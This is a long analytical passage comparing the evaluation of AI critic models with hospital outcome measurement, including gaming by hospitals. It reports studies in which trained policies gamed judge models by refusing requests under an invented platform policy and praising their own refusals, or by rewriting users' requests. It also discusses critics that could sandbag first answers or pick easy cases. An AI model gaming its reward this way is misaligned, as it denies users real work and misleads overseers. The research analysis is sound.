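In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied similar controls to training data. They trained a model to turn a first answer and a critique into a better solution, then tested it on new problems without critiques. Three versions of the training data had the same roughly 10,000 problems, first answers and target solutions, and differed only in the critiques. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

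| Benchmark | Relevant critique | Critique of another problem | Generic critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| AMC23 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME24 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

On the first three benchmarks, relevant critiques led to the best results and irrelevant ones to the worst, as in the WritingBench experiment. Some of these differences are based on very few problems. AIME24 has only 30, so the 4.4-point lead of relevant critiques over generic ones is little more than one problem per run.

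On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the content of the critiques made no difference. The model had already scored 85.3% before this training, and none of the three versions improved it much. Scores that barely change can't be used to tell good critiques from bad ones, so this result doesn't show that content is unimportant for easier mathematics.

### Adjustment by design

Giving one reviser several critiques of the same response holds the reviser and the response constant, including features that nobody has thought to record. Hospitals cannot do this with their patients. Differences in score between the revisions can then come only from the critiques and chance, and repeating the revisions reduces the part due to chance. Kim and colleagues used four critiques per response when training their critic, and Li and colleagues used eight.

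Comparing critiques only with each other doesn't show whether any of them is better than no critique. Suppose a reviser is right 60% of the time without a critique, and 30%, 40%, 40% and 50% of the time with each of four critiques. The training algorithm GRPO, which compares each score with the group's average, would reinforce the fourth critique even though it lowers the reviser's accuracy from 60% to 50%.

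Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tried using a critique's effect as the critic's reward. Their critic advises an agent partway through a task. They ran the agent from that point both with and without the advice, and rewarded the critic with the difference in the final result. In one version, both runs used the same random numbers so that luck would tend to affect them alike. This works only while the two texts stay roughly aligned, and an added critique soon makes them diverge.

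In trials on 20 tasks, neither version was clearly better than rewarding the final result alone, so Polezhaev and colleagues kept the simpler reward. This isn't surprising, because subtracting the same baseline from every critique's reward doesn't change how the critiques rank, as with the revision gain in Critique-RL. The subtraction matters more for deciding whether to use a critic at all.

### The answer depends on the reviser

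Even a well-controlled effect applies only to the reviser tested. Polezhaev and colleagues gave the same two critics to four agents, which had to answer questions by combining facts from several passages. One critic was Kimi K3, a large model prompted to give advice, and the other was a small model they had trained to advise Qwen3-4B. Success rates are in per cent and effects in percentage points.

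| Agent | Success without a critic | Effect of Kimi K3 as critic | Effect of the trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | +7.6 | +25.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | +7.6 | +13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | −5.5 | +9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | −8.4 | +12.4 |

A developer who tested Kimi K3's advice only on Qwen3-4B would have adopted it, but one who tested it on Kimi K3 itself would have rejected it. The trained critic helped all four agents, though it helped the one it had trained with about twice as much as any other. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these are the effects of having a critic available. Comparing only the runs in which an agent asked would again mean comparing unequal groups, because agents may ask more often when they are struggling.

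In the WritingBench experiments, replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B as the reviser raised the gain by about 3.1 points on the 100-point scale, with the same first responses and critiques. That is more than the 1.81 points due to the matched critique in the earlier test. The larger model followed the critiques more closely, according to a judge model, but it may also be better at rewriting without a critique. This comparison had no runs without a critique, so it can't separate these two possible causes of the larger gain.

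A critic can also learn to suit a particular reviser. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different reviser, and then used all three to help Qwen3-8B.

| Reviser used to train the critic | Qwen3-8B's score | Gain over 72.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | 2.29 |

These gains are in Qwen3-8B's first responses, not in revisions. The researchers trained it on revisions that a judge preferred to the original first responses, then scored its new first responses. The matched critic beat the two critics trained with other revisers by 0.88 and 1.34 points, so most of the benefit carried over from those critics. The table doesn't show how much Qwen3-8B would have gained from training on revisions made without a critique. It's also unclear how much the three scores would change if someone repeated the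 training.

### Failed responses tend to improve anyway

Many tests revise only responses that failed. This makes any critic look better because of *regression to the mean*. A group chosen for its bad results usually does better next time, since some of those results were bad luck.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems. It has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 easier ones and a 20% chance of solving each of 500 harder ones. On the first attempt, it fails on 100 of the easier problems and 400 of the harder ones. If it tries those 500 again, it will solve about 80 of each kind. In a test where only failed answers are revised, this would count as a 32% repair rate, although the model received no critique and learned nothing. A second attempt at the other 500 problems would turn about 160 right answers into wrong ones, so total accuracy would stay about the same.

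In each of İşcan's 290 cases, the models had failed eight times in a row, but fresh attempts still solved 26 of them (9%).

Revising the same failed responses with and without a critique mostly separates the critique's effect from the reviser's ability. Regression to the mean raises both sets of scores, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the critique's effect on failed responses. This comparison doesn't measure whether the critic makes right answers worse, so a test of a critic for general use should include right answers too.

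### How many revisions a test needs

Chance is the last influence to deal with, and it can require a large experiment. Suppose each response goes to the reviser twice, once with a critique and once without. The number of responses needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × σ ÷ δ)²

where δ is the effect to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores for one response. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of two points:

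| Type of score | Assumed σ | Responses | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, marked from 0 to 100 | 10 points | about 200 | about 400 |
| Right or wrong, counted as 100 or 0 | 45 points | about 4,000 | about 8,000 |

For writing, the assumed standard deviation of the difference between two responses' scores (σ = 10 points) is cautious. WritingBench scores averaged over 1,000 tasks varied by about 0.1 points between runs, so a single response's score varies by about 3 points (0.1 × √1,000) and the difference between two by 4 to 5. Assuming 10 allows for critiques that help some responses much more than others. A test on 1,000 tasks can then detect effects of about 0.9 points. The 1.81 points due to the matched critique are well above that, but the 0.42-point drop from no critique to shuffled critiques could be chance.

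Right-or-wrong scores vary much more because a single revision can only score 0 or 100. A σ of 45 points means the two revisions of a response get different marks about a fifth of the time. The standard errors that Polezhaev and colleagues report imply a similar rate for two runs of the same agent on the same question. Their tests used 200 questions with eight runs each and could at best detect an effect of about three points. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages, the trained critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by only 0.8 points, which a test of this size can't distinguish from no effect.

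The test needs only 8,000 revisions because both conditions use the same first responses. If each condition used different, randomly chosen problems, and about half the revisions were right, it would need nearly 20,000. Subtracting the first response's score doesn't always help. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that when a model writes a new first response for each revision, subtracting its score adds that response's random variation to the result. Subtracting the average score of several first responses adds much less variation.

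## How outcome measures are gamed

Risk adjustment and control runs can correct for chance and for differences between patients or revisers, but not for people or models that change their behaviour because someone is scoring them. A hospital can improve a poor mortality ratio by giving better care, but also by recording its patients as sicker, turning away the riskiest ones, or changing what gets counted. Hospitals have worked under published scores and financial penalties for decades, so there is far more evidence of gaming in health care than in tests of AI critics.

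### Recording patients as sicker

In 1989, New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). From December 1990 the state published each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, with and without risk adjustment, and from 1992 it also published rates for individual surgeons. Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the recorded risk factors of New York's bypass patients had risen sharply after publication began. Recording more illness raises a hospital's expected number of deaths, so its adjusted death rate can fall even if nothing changes for the patients.

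Recorded illness can rise for reasons other than gaming. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* lists three possible causes: doctors may adopt wider definitions of a disease, hospitals may code more aggressively, or patients may be sicker. Hospitals may also have left many conditions unrecorded before anyone had a reason to record them.

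Hospital mortality figures in England show how much recording can affect an outcome measure, even without proof of manipulation. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) applied one risk model to the whole period. The share of patients with other recorded illnesses rose from 26% to 35%, while their average age rose by only about a year. The national mortality index fell by 24%, from 112 to 85. When the researchers left other illnesses out of the model, it fell by 18%, from 108 to 89, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement depended on the recorded illnesses. The researchers thought the rise in recorded illnesses was more likely due to better recording than to sicker patients.

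Fitting one model to all the years made this effect visible. The official index recalculates its risk weights every quarter, so when every hospital records more, the increases largely cancel out. A hospital improves its position by recording more than the others.

The United States has a similar problem with readmissions. Its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program penalises hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days, adjusting for how ill they were. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* reports that adjusted readmission rates after heart attacks were flat before the government announced the programme. They then fell by 0.059 percentage points a month (about 0.7 a year) until the penalties began, and by 0.042 points a month (about 0.5 a year) afterwards.

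Some of the reductions credited to the programme seem to have come from the adjustment. In January 2011, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, let hospitals list more secondary diagnoses on each claim. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* found that recorded severity rose sharply at that point, most of all at larger hospitals. It cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2018), which linked a substantial proportion of the estimated fall in readmissions to higher recorded severity. Ody and colleagues (2019) also examined the effect of allowing more diagnoses.

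A longer form can raise recorded severity without anyone trying to influence a score. Payments to hospitals for adopting health information technology led to a modest rise in recorded severity, but that rise was concentrated in the diagnoses covered by the readmission penalties, which is harder to explain innocently. Together, the changes in recorded severity improved predictions of who would be readmitted by only about 1%.

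### Checking the records

An auditor can compare diagnosis codes with measurements that are harder to exaggerate. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates of changing sepsis severity and burden* did this with nine years of clinical data. Over time, hospitals assigned organ failure codes to more of the patients who showed objective signs of it. But the code for acute kidney failure also came to describe milder cases. Patients who received it had, on average, smaller and smaller changes in creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

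Fuller recording can be a real improvement. The audit cites an earlier study in which doctors had properly documented acute kidney injury in only 43% of patients whose creatinine had doubled. An auditor who only counted codes could mistake correcting such omissions for exaggeration.

Another remedy is to separate the illnesses that patients arrive with from those they develop in hospital. In 2014 Medicare began requiring hospitals to mark which diagnoses were present on admission. *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models From Medicare Claims Data* found that adding these markers, along with more detailed diagnosis codes, improved predictions of death for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The markers stop a complication of poor care from counting towards the patient's risk on arrival, although hospital staff still decide what to mark.

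Analysts can also leave out any risk factor whose recording the hospital controls, as Jacques and colleagues did with patients' other illnesses. This removes the reward for recording more illnesses, but a hospital whose patients really do have more of them will look worse, and its surgeons will have a stronger reason to avoid such patients.

### Choosing healthier patients

Surgeons usually have more information about a patient than the risk model uses. Two patients may both have diabetes on their records, but a surgeon can see that one has a much more severe form. The surgeon can decline that patient and avoid a risk that the risk adjustment would understate.

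*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing bypass results. The study used insurance records for nearly all older Americans who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994, and compared the change in the two states with the change elsewhere. It measured how ill patients had been mainly by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

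The design relies on surgeons having more choice over their bypass patients than over which heart-attack patients arrive. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can choose whom to operate on, whereas an ambulance usually takes a heart-attack patient to a nearby hospital. If surgeons were avoiding sicker patients, bypass patients should have become healthier relative to heart-attack patients in the two states, but not elsewhere.

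| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990–1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

After controlling for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that, because of report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery had been about 4% to 5% less ill beforehand.

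They then followed the heart-attack patients for a year. The next table gives the estimated effects of report cards in percentage points. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. The ranges cover two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to influence doctors.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
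|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | about 0 |
| Angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) | −1.0 to −1.7 | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

The extra bypass operations all went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and substantially more heart failure. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since only the highest estimate for sicker patients was statistically significant. As supporters of the report cards had hoped, more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good in the short run.

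Earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a study of older patients, which found that New York's bypass results improved significantly faster than the national average. By 1992 the state had the country's lowest risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) also credited the report cards with large improvements.

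Dranove and colleagues replied that these studies had looked only at patients who received the operation. When they did the same with their own data, they too found that the share of patients who died within a year fell, by about one percentage point, which they attributed to the healthier mix of patients. An analyst using the same records could therefore find that report cards saved lives or did harm, depending on whether the analysis covered only people who had surgery or people with heart disease in general.

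This explains how the earlier result could be misleading, but it doesn't show that no surgeon improved. Dranove and colleagues had only two states with report cards, and anything else that changed heart care there in the same years could have affected their estimates. When they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the increase in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients still was. They also had at most the first four years of data and accepted that the long-run benefits could be large. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to stop practising after a report card came out, which is one possible benefit.

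Surgeons' own accounts of their decisions support the selection account. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, which Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* later found a similar pattern for a different treatment. Patients whose hearts suddenly could not pump enough blood were less likely to receive a mechanical pump in states that published outcomes. States differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of trends.

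Public reporting has had better results elsewhere. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies from several countries and found moderate evidence that public reporting encourages hospitals to improve and leads to better clinical outcomes. Patient selection and real improvement can happen together, and no one can tell from a falling death rate among surgical patients how much each contributed.

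Dranove and colleagues proposed reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. If a surgeon turned away a heart-attack patient who then died, the death would still count in the hospital's figures. California and Wisconsin already reported by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of selection there. But they had not expected those report cards to have much influence, so this is a weak test of the proposal.

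### Changing what gets counted

A hospital can also improve its score by changing how the outcome is measured. In the early 2000s the English health service gave hospitals star ratings that depended partly on waiting times. Prang and colleagues list a study by Besley and colleagues (2009), which found that the number of patients waiting between 9 and 12 months fell by 67%. Hospitals had strong reasons to reduce this number, and they could do it by treating people sooner, recording a later start to the wait, or removing people from the list. Bevan and Hood (2006) asked how far gaming had offset the reported improvements. Auditors can answer that question only by tracing individual patients from referral to treatment, because the published number is the same whichever method a hospital uses.

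Palliative-care coding can also distort a mortality ratio. Patients who receive palliative care are often expected to die, so a risk model that includes the code gives them a high predicted risk. But staff may assign the code after realising that a patient is dying, in which case the prediction uses information about the outcome.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, a model gives each a 5% risk of death, and 60 die. Expected deaths are 50, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, is 120. If staff give a palliative-care code to 20 of the dying patients, and the model gives patients with that code a 60% risk, expected deaths rise to 61. The ratio falls to 98, even though the same 60 people die.

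*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* describes a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the percentage of UK deaths recorded under palliative care, and treats it as an abuse of performance data. Some of the rise may have had other causes, such as more patients receiving palliative care. The safest remedy is to leave the palliative care code out of the model, as Telstra Health UK has since done with its mortality ratio.

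Discharging dying patients also lowers a mortality ratio that counts only deaths in hospital. Jacques and colleagues noted that the official English index should be less sensitive to discharge policies, because it includes deaths within 30 days of discharge as well.

### Starting scores and chosen cases in AI tests

For an AI critic, the nearest equivalent of a patient's recorded risk is the score of the first response. A low first score leaves more room for improvement. If one model wrote both the first response and the revision, and training rewarded it for improvement, it could learn to give a poor first answer. ReCrit, for example, gives a larger reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one. If training applied these rewards to the first answer as well as the second, the model would get a higher reward for making a deliberate mistake it could reliably correct than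 for answering correctly both times.

A model that critiques its own answers could inflate its measured gain by making its first answers worse, though researchers haven't shown this happening. In RealCritic, o1-mini gained most from self-critique where its first answers were unusually poor, but nothing suggests that it had learned to make them poor. Experimenters can prevent the problem by taking the first answers from a model that training doesn't change, as in Critique-RL, and by reporting final accuracy alongside the gain.

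Critique-RL reports that some critics were conservative and tended to leave answers alone, somewhat like surgeons who decline difficult operations. Unlike those surgeons, the critics could not remove a difficult case from their results by approving it, because Xi and colleagues scored every response.

If a test scored only the responses a critic objected to, the critic could raise its score by objecting only to errors that are easy to repair. Suppose 100 responses are wrong, and the reviser can repair 90% of 40 easy ones and 20% of 60 hard ones. A critic that objects to all of them has a repair rate of 48%. One that objects only to the easy ones has a repair rate of 90%, although it leads to 36 repairs instead of 48. No experiment described so far has found a critic learning to do this. The remedy, as with bypass surgery, is to count every case that needed help, whether or not the critic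 objected.

### Fresh solutions passed off as critiques

When the same model writes the critique and the correction, it can solve the problem from scratch, write something that looks like a critique, and present its own solution as the correction.

Tang and colleagues anticipated this in RealCritic. They tell the critic to rewrite a solution only from its first error, which makes an unrelated solution easier to notice. They also designed a check in which another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads each critique to see whether it breaks the rules by solving the problem before criticising the response, or by pointing out an error and then avoiding it with a different solution instead of repairing it.

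Experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen critiques by hand and found that 98% followed the required format, so Tang and colleagues did not make the automatic check compulsory in the benchmark. This suggests that open violations were rare among the models tested, though with a sample of 100 the true rate could be several per cent. The two violations found are too few to show how well the automatic check detects them.

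The check also can't rule out a less visible version, in which a model works out the answer itself and then searches the original solution for the place where it diverges. The resulting critique would follow the format and might be correct. None of the models in RealCritic had been trained to maximise their scores on the test, and training on a similar reward would increase the incentive to find a shortcut.

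Having a separate model revise the answer still leaves room for gaming, because the critic could put a complete solution in its critique for the reviser to copy. This may not matter to a developer who only wants right answers. A developer who wants to know whether the critic can find faults could add a run in which the reviser receives only the critic's final answer. If the reviser does as well as it did with the full critique, the rest of the critique contributed little.

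RealCritic compares every final answer with a known correct one, which gives it one strong protection. A critic may take a shortcut to the right answer, but it can't get credit for a wrong answer by describing it persuasively. That protection disappears when another model decides whether the outcome is good.

### Policies that learned to persuade the judge

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better for training than judges that score directly. Ordinary requests have no answer key, so the researchers used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the *gold-standard judge* and treated its scores as the truth.

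The experiment had three stages.

1. The gold-standard judge scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score. The reasoning judges also learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, followed by a round of reinforcement learning.
2. Each smaller judge supplied the rewards for training policies with GRPO. The policies began as three small language models, including Llama-3.1-8B.
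3. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests at different points in training.

Whichever judge trained them, most policies eventually earned almost the highest possible score from that judge. But the gold-standard judge's scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges rose at first and then fell sharply. Using a larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either. The gold-standard scores of policies trained with the main reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

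| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
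| 8B, reasoning, taught the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

The middle column measures agreement on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement. It predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that collapsed, while one of the two successful judges had lower agreement than either 14B judge.

When Liu and colleagues read the responses behind this apparent success for reasoning judges, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. When one user wanted at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a platform policy that prohibited such writing. It then made up the text of that policy and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected.

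The sudden rise after several hundred steps is consistent with the policy producing an effective pattern by chance, which training then reinforced. This would not require any intent to deceive.

This is a serious failure for outcome validation. A developer who compared judges by the gold-standard scores of the policies trained with them would have chosen the reasoning judges. Both the gold-standard scores and the training rewards were wrong because they came from models whose scores the text could manipulate.

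### A second judge is not always enough

The usual protection against gaming is to score a policy with a judge that did not supply its training rewards. This exposed the gaming by policies trained with non-reasoning judges, because their training scores rose while their gold-standard scores fell. It failed to do so for policies trained with reasoning judges, perhaps because those judges had learned to reason like the gold-standard judge and so shared its weaknesses.

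That can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't part of the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on the hard-prompts section. Policies based on the other two small models did not do as well.

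Liu and colleagues then trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared two responses instead of scoring one. The policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, just behind o3 on both. It redefined the user's request by adding requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two policies used different methods, but both relied on text addressed to the judge instead of a better answer for the user.

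Warning the judge did not help much either. The original instructions already included rules against such attempts, since the researchers had seen similar behaviour in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it. Newer judges may be harder to persuade than GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are no longer among the strongest models. The experiment gives no evidence on that, but it shows that a small policy can find weaknesses in a much larger judge.

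Reading a sample of the responses revealed what two strong judges had missed. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can catch the problem with less effort, because adding praise to a wrong answer doesn't make it match the answer key. A developer training a policy for open-ended writing could include some checkable tasks and see whether scores on them rise with the judge's scores. These tasks would not cover every kind of request, but a policy that had begun refusing everything would fail them.

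Critics might learn the same thing, but the experiment tested only policies. The risk is greatest when a critic's reward depends on whether a judge prefers the revised response. The critic could then learn to recommend changes that impress the judge, such as adding a confident statement that the response meets every requirement. The reviser would follow the advice, the revision gain would be positive, and a control run without the critique would show that the critique had caused the gain.

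## Whether hospitals that follow recommended care have fewer deaths

Health services also judge hospitals by process measures, such as the share of heart-attack patients who receive aspirin. A hospital gets credit for giving the right treatment whether or not the patient survives, so it has less reason to turn the sickest patients away than if it were judged by death rates. Randomised trials have shown that many of the recommended drugs help patients. Since the 2000s, researchers have also tested whether the hospitals that most reliably give recommended care have lower death rates.

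### Heart attacks in the United States

In the early 2000s, US regulators scored hospitals on seven measures of heart-attack care. Five covered prescriptions, including aspirin and beta-blockers, and the other two covered advice on stopping smoking and the time taken to reopen a blocked artery. In *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006), Bradley, Herrin and colleagues compared these scores with risk-adjusted 30-day death rates among patients aged 66 or over at 962 hospitals. Some of the measures were significantly correlated with death rates, but together they explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

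Werner and Bradlow studied 3,657 hospitals and ten process measures in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006). For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of the scores had a 30-day death rate 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th. After a year the gap was 1.2 points. The gap was 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia and at most 0.2 for heart failure. When they compared hospitals that scored well on every measure with those that scored badly on every measure, the gap for heart attacks was 0.8 to 1.8 points. For heart failure, the high-scoring hospitals had higher estimated death rates, though the differences could have been due to chance.

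Jha and colleagues described a similar result more favourably. According to the Commonwealth Fund (2007), they found that patients at high-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the same three conditions. For heart attacks, the medical news outlet Patient Care reports a predicted death rate of 10.8% in the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals and nearly one percentage point lower in the highest-scoring quarter. One death in every hundred patients is well worth preventing, but a gap that size helps little in predicting which of two particular hospitals has the lower death rate.

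The link looked stronger in Peterson, Roe and colleagues' *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes* (2006). The study covered 64,775 patients at 350 US hospitals who had acute coronary syndrome without ST elevation, a category that includes most heart attacks. Guidelines recommended nine drug treatments, four on arrival and five at discharge, and doctors gave them 74% of the time when they were suitable. The median hospital rate was 63% in the lowest quarter of hospitals and 82% in the highest. In the lowest quarter, 6.36% of patients died in hospital, compared with 4.17% in the highest. After adjustment for patients' risks, each 10-point increase in a hospital's rate was associated with 10% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%).

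Even here, the correlation between hospitals' scores and their death rates was only −0.30, or 9% of the variation. Some of the raw gap probably came from transfers. The study left out transferred patients because their outcomes were unknown. Hospitals without heart surgeons often transfer their healthier patients and keep the sicker ones, which raises their death rates. When Peterson and colleagues looked only at hospitals that performed bypass surgery, which transferred few patients, the gap narrowed from 2.2 points to 0.7.

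### Heart failure and surgery

The evidence for heart failure is weaker. According to Citeline's *Research In Brief*, Fonarow and colleagues (2007) followed 5,791 patients from 91 US hospitals for 60 to 90 days after discharge. Of the five official measures, only prescribing an ACE inhibitor or a related drug was associated with fewer deaths or readmissions. Patients sent home with a beta-blocker also did better, but prescribing one was not an official measure. The follow-up may have been too short for some kinds of care to show an effect, although Fonarow and colleagues noted that the weeks after discharge are the most dangerous for these patients.

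*Association of National Hospital Quality Measure adherence with long-term mortality and readmissions* (Shahian, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) compared patients within one hospital, Massachusetts General, so differences between hospitals could not affect the result. Heart-attack and pneumonia patients who received at least half of the recommended care had better survival over the next year than those who received less. Among heart-failure patients, survival was best for those who received less than half of the recommended care and worst for those who received most but not all of it.

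Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of more than 325,000 patients who had high-risk surgery at nearly 2,200 hospitals. The hospitals that followed the recommended processes most closely did not have fewer deaths or complications.

### A 96% reduction in the odds of death

A British study found a far larger effect. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators* (Bebb, Hall and colleagues, 2017) analysed 118,075 heart-attack patients at 211 hospitals in England and Wales. European cardiologists had proposed 20 quality indicators, 16 of which could be calculated from the national heart-attack register. Better performance on 11 of them was associated with lower mortality within 30 days. The strongest link was with a composite score, which covers nine kinds of care and measures the share a patient received of those they were eligible for. Each additional percentage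 point on this score was associated with 3% lower mortality.

| Share of eligible care received | Odds of death relative to patients who received none |
|---|---|
| Less than 40% | 0.42 |
| 40% to less than 80% | 0.15 |
| 80% or more | 0.04 |

An odds ratio of 0.04 is a 96% reduction in the odds of death. If 4% of the patients in the bottom row died, about half of those who received none of the nine kinds of care must have died. For the care to have caused the whole reduction, each kind would have had to cut the odds of death by 30%, with no overlap between their effects (0.7⁹ = 0.04). That isn't credible, especially since several of the study's indicators are prescriptions at discharge, which cannot save someone who dies in hospital.

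Much of the difference may have arisen because patients who die early cannot receive later care. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*, because anyone in the treated group must have lived long enough to get the treatment. Bebb and colleagues excluded treatments that were unsuitable for a patient, but they don't mention excluding patients who died before they could be treated.

The bias alone can produce an odds ratio of 0.04. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 7% die within 30 days, as in the British study, and the treatments have no effect. On the first day, 300 patients die before receiving any treatment. Staff treat all the others except 300, whom they miss at random.

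| | Patients | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, died on the first day | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Untreated, survived the first day | 300 | 12 | 288 |
| Treated | 9,400 | 388 | 9,012 |

The odds of death are 388 ÷ 9,012 for treated patients and 312 ÷ 288 for untreated ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.04. But among patients who survived the first day, about 4% die whether or not they are treated.

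The real treatments surely help, but the odds ratio doesn't show how much. The figure of 3% per percentage point has the same problem. A hospital at the upper quartile of the composite score was 11.5 points ahead of one at the lower quartile. If each point cut the odds of death by 3%, that difference alone would lower a death rate of 7.9% to 5.7%. The quartiles for hospitals' adjusted death rates were 7.9% and 5.4%, so the composite would account for nearly the whole gap between them, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% of variation that Bradley and colleagues could explain.

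Peterson and colleagues handled early deaths more carefully. They excluded patients who died within 24 hours from the scores for treatments on arrival, and everyone who died in hospital from the scores for discharge prescriptions.

### Counting the studies for and against

Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007) reviewed 36 studies containing 51 comparisons between quality of care and risk-adjusted mortality. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 comparisons, though three of those results depended on a single unusual hospital. Sixteen comparisons showed no correlation, and in the other nine better care went with higher mortality.

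Favourable results still outnumbered unfavourable ones by almost three to one, which suggests a relationship exists, but it is too inconsistent to rely on. One study of heart attacks found better care at hospitals with low mortality, while another found better care at hospitals with high mortality. Pitches and colleagues noted that most hospitals treat too few patients for even a doubling of the death rate to be statistically significant, so some of the 16 comparisons may have missed a real link.

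In France, Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital quality measures*, compared five process indicators with standardised mortality ratios at up to 1,068 hospitals. Only two were linked to mortality. Hospitals with more complete anaesthetic records had lower mortality at 30 days but not at 60 or 90. The other indicator was whether staff recorded patients' weight within two days of admission. According to the fitted model, hospitals that did this for every patient would have had about half the 60-day mortality of hospitals that did it for none. Prescribing four recommended drugs after a heart attack, the indicator with the most obvious connection to survival, showed no link, though the estimate was very imprecise.

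Newer reviews leave the question largely unsettled. *Variation in clinical outcomes and process of care measures* (Lawrence, Lim and McKeever, 2020) reviewed 22 studies of pneumonia. Hospitals differed consistently in how they treated patients, for example in how soon they gave antibiotics, but only five of the 11 studies that tested for differences in hospital mortality found any. The few studies that examined both found differences in care without differences in mortality.

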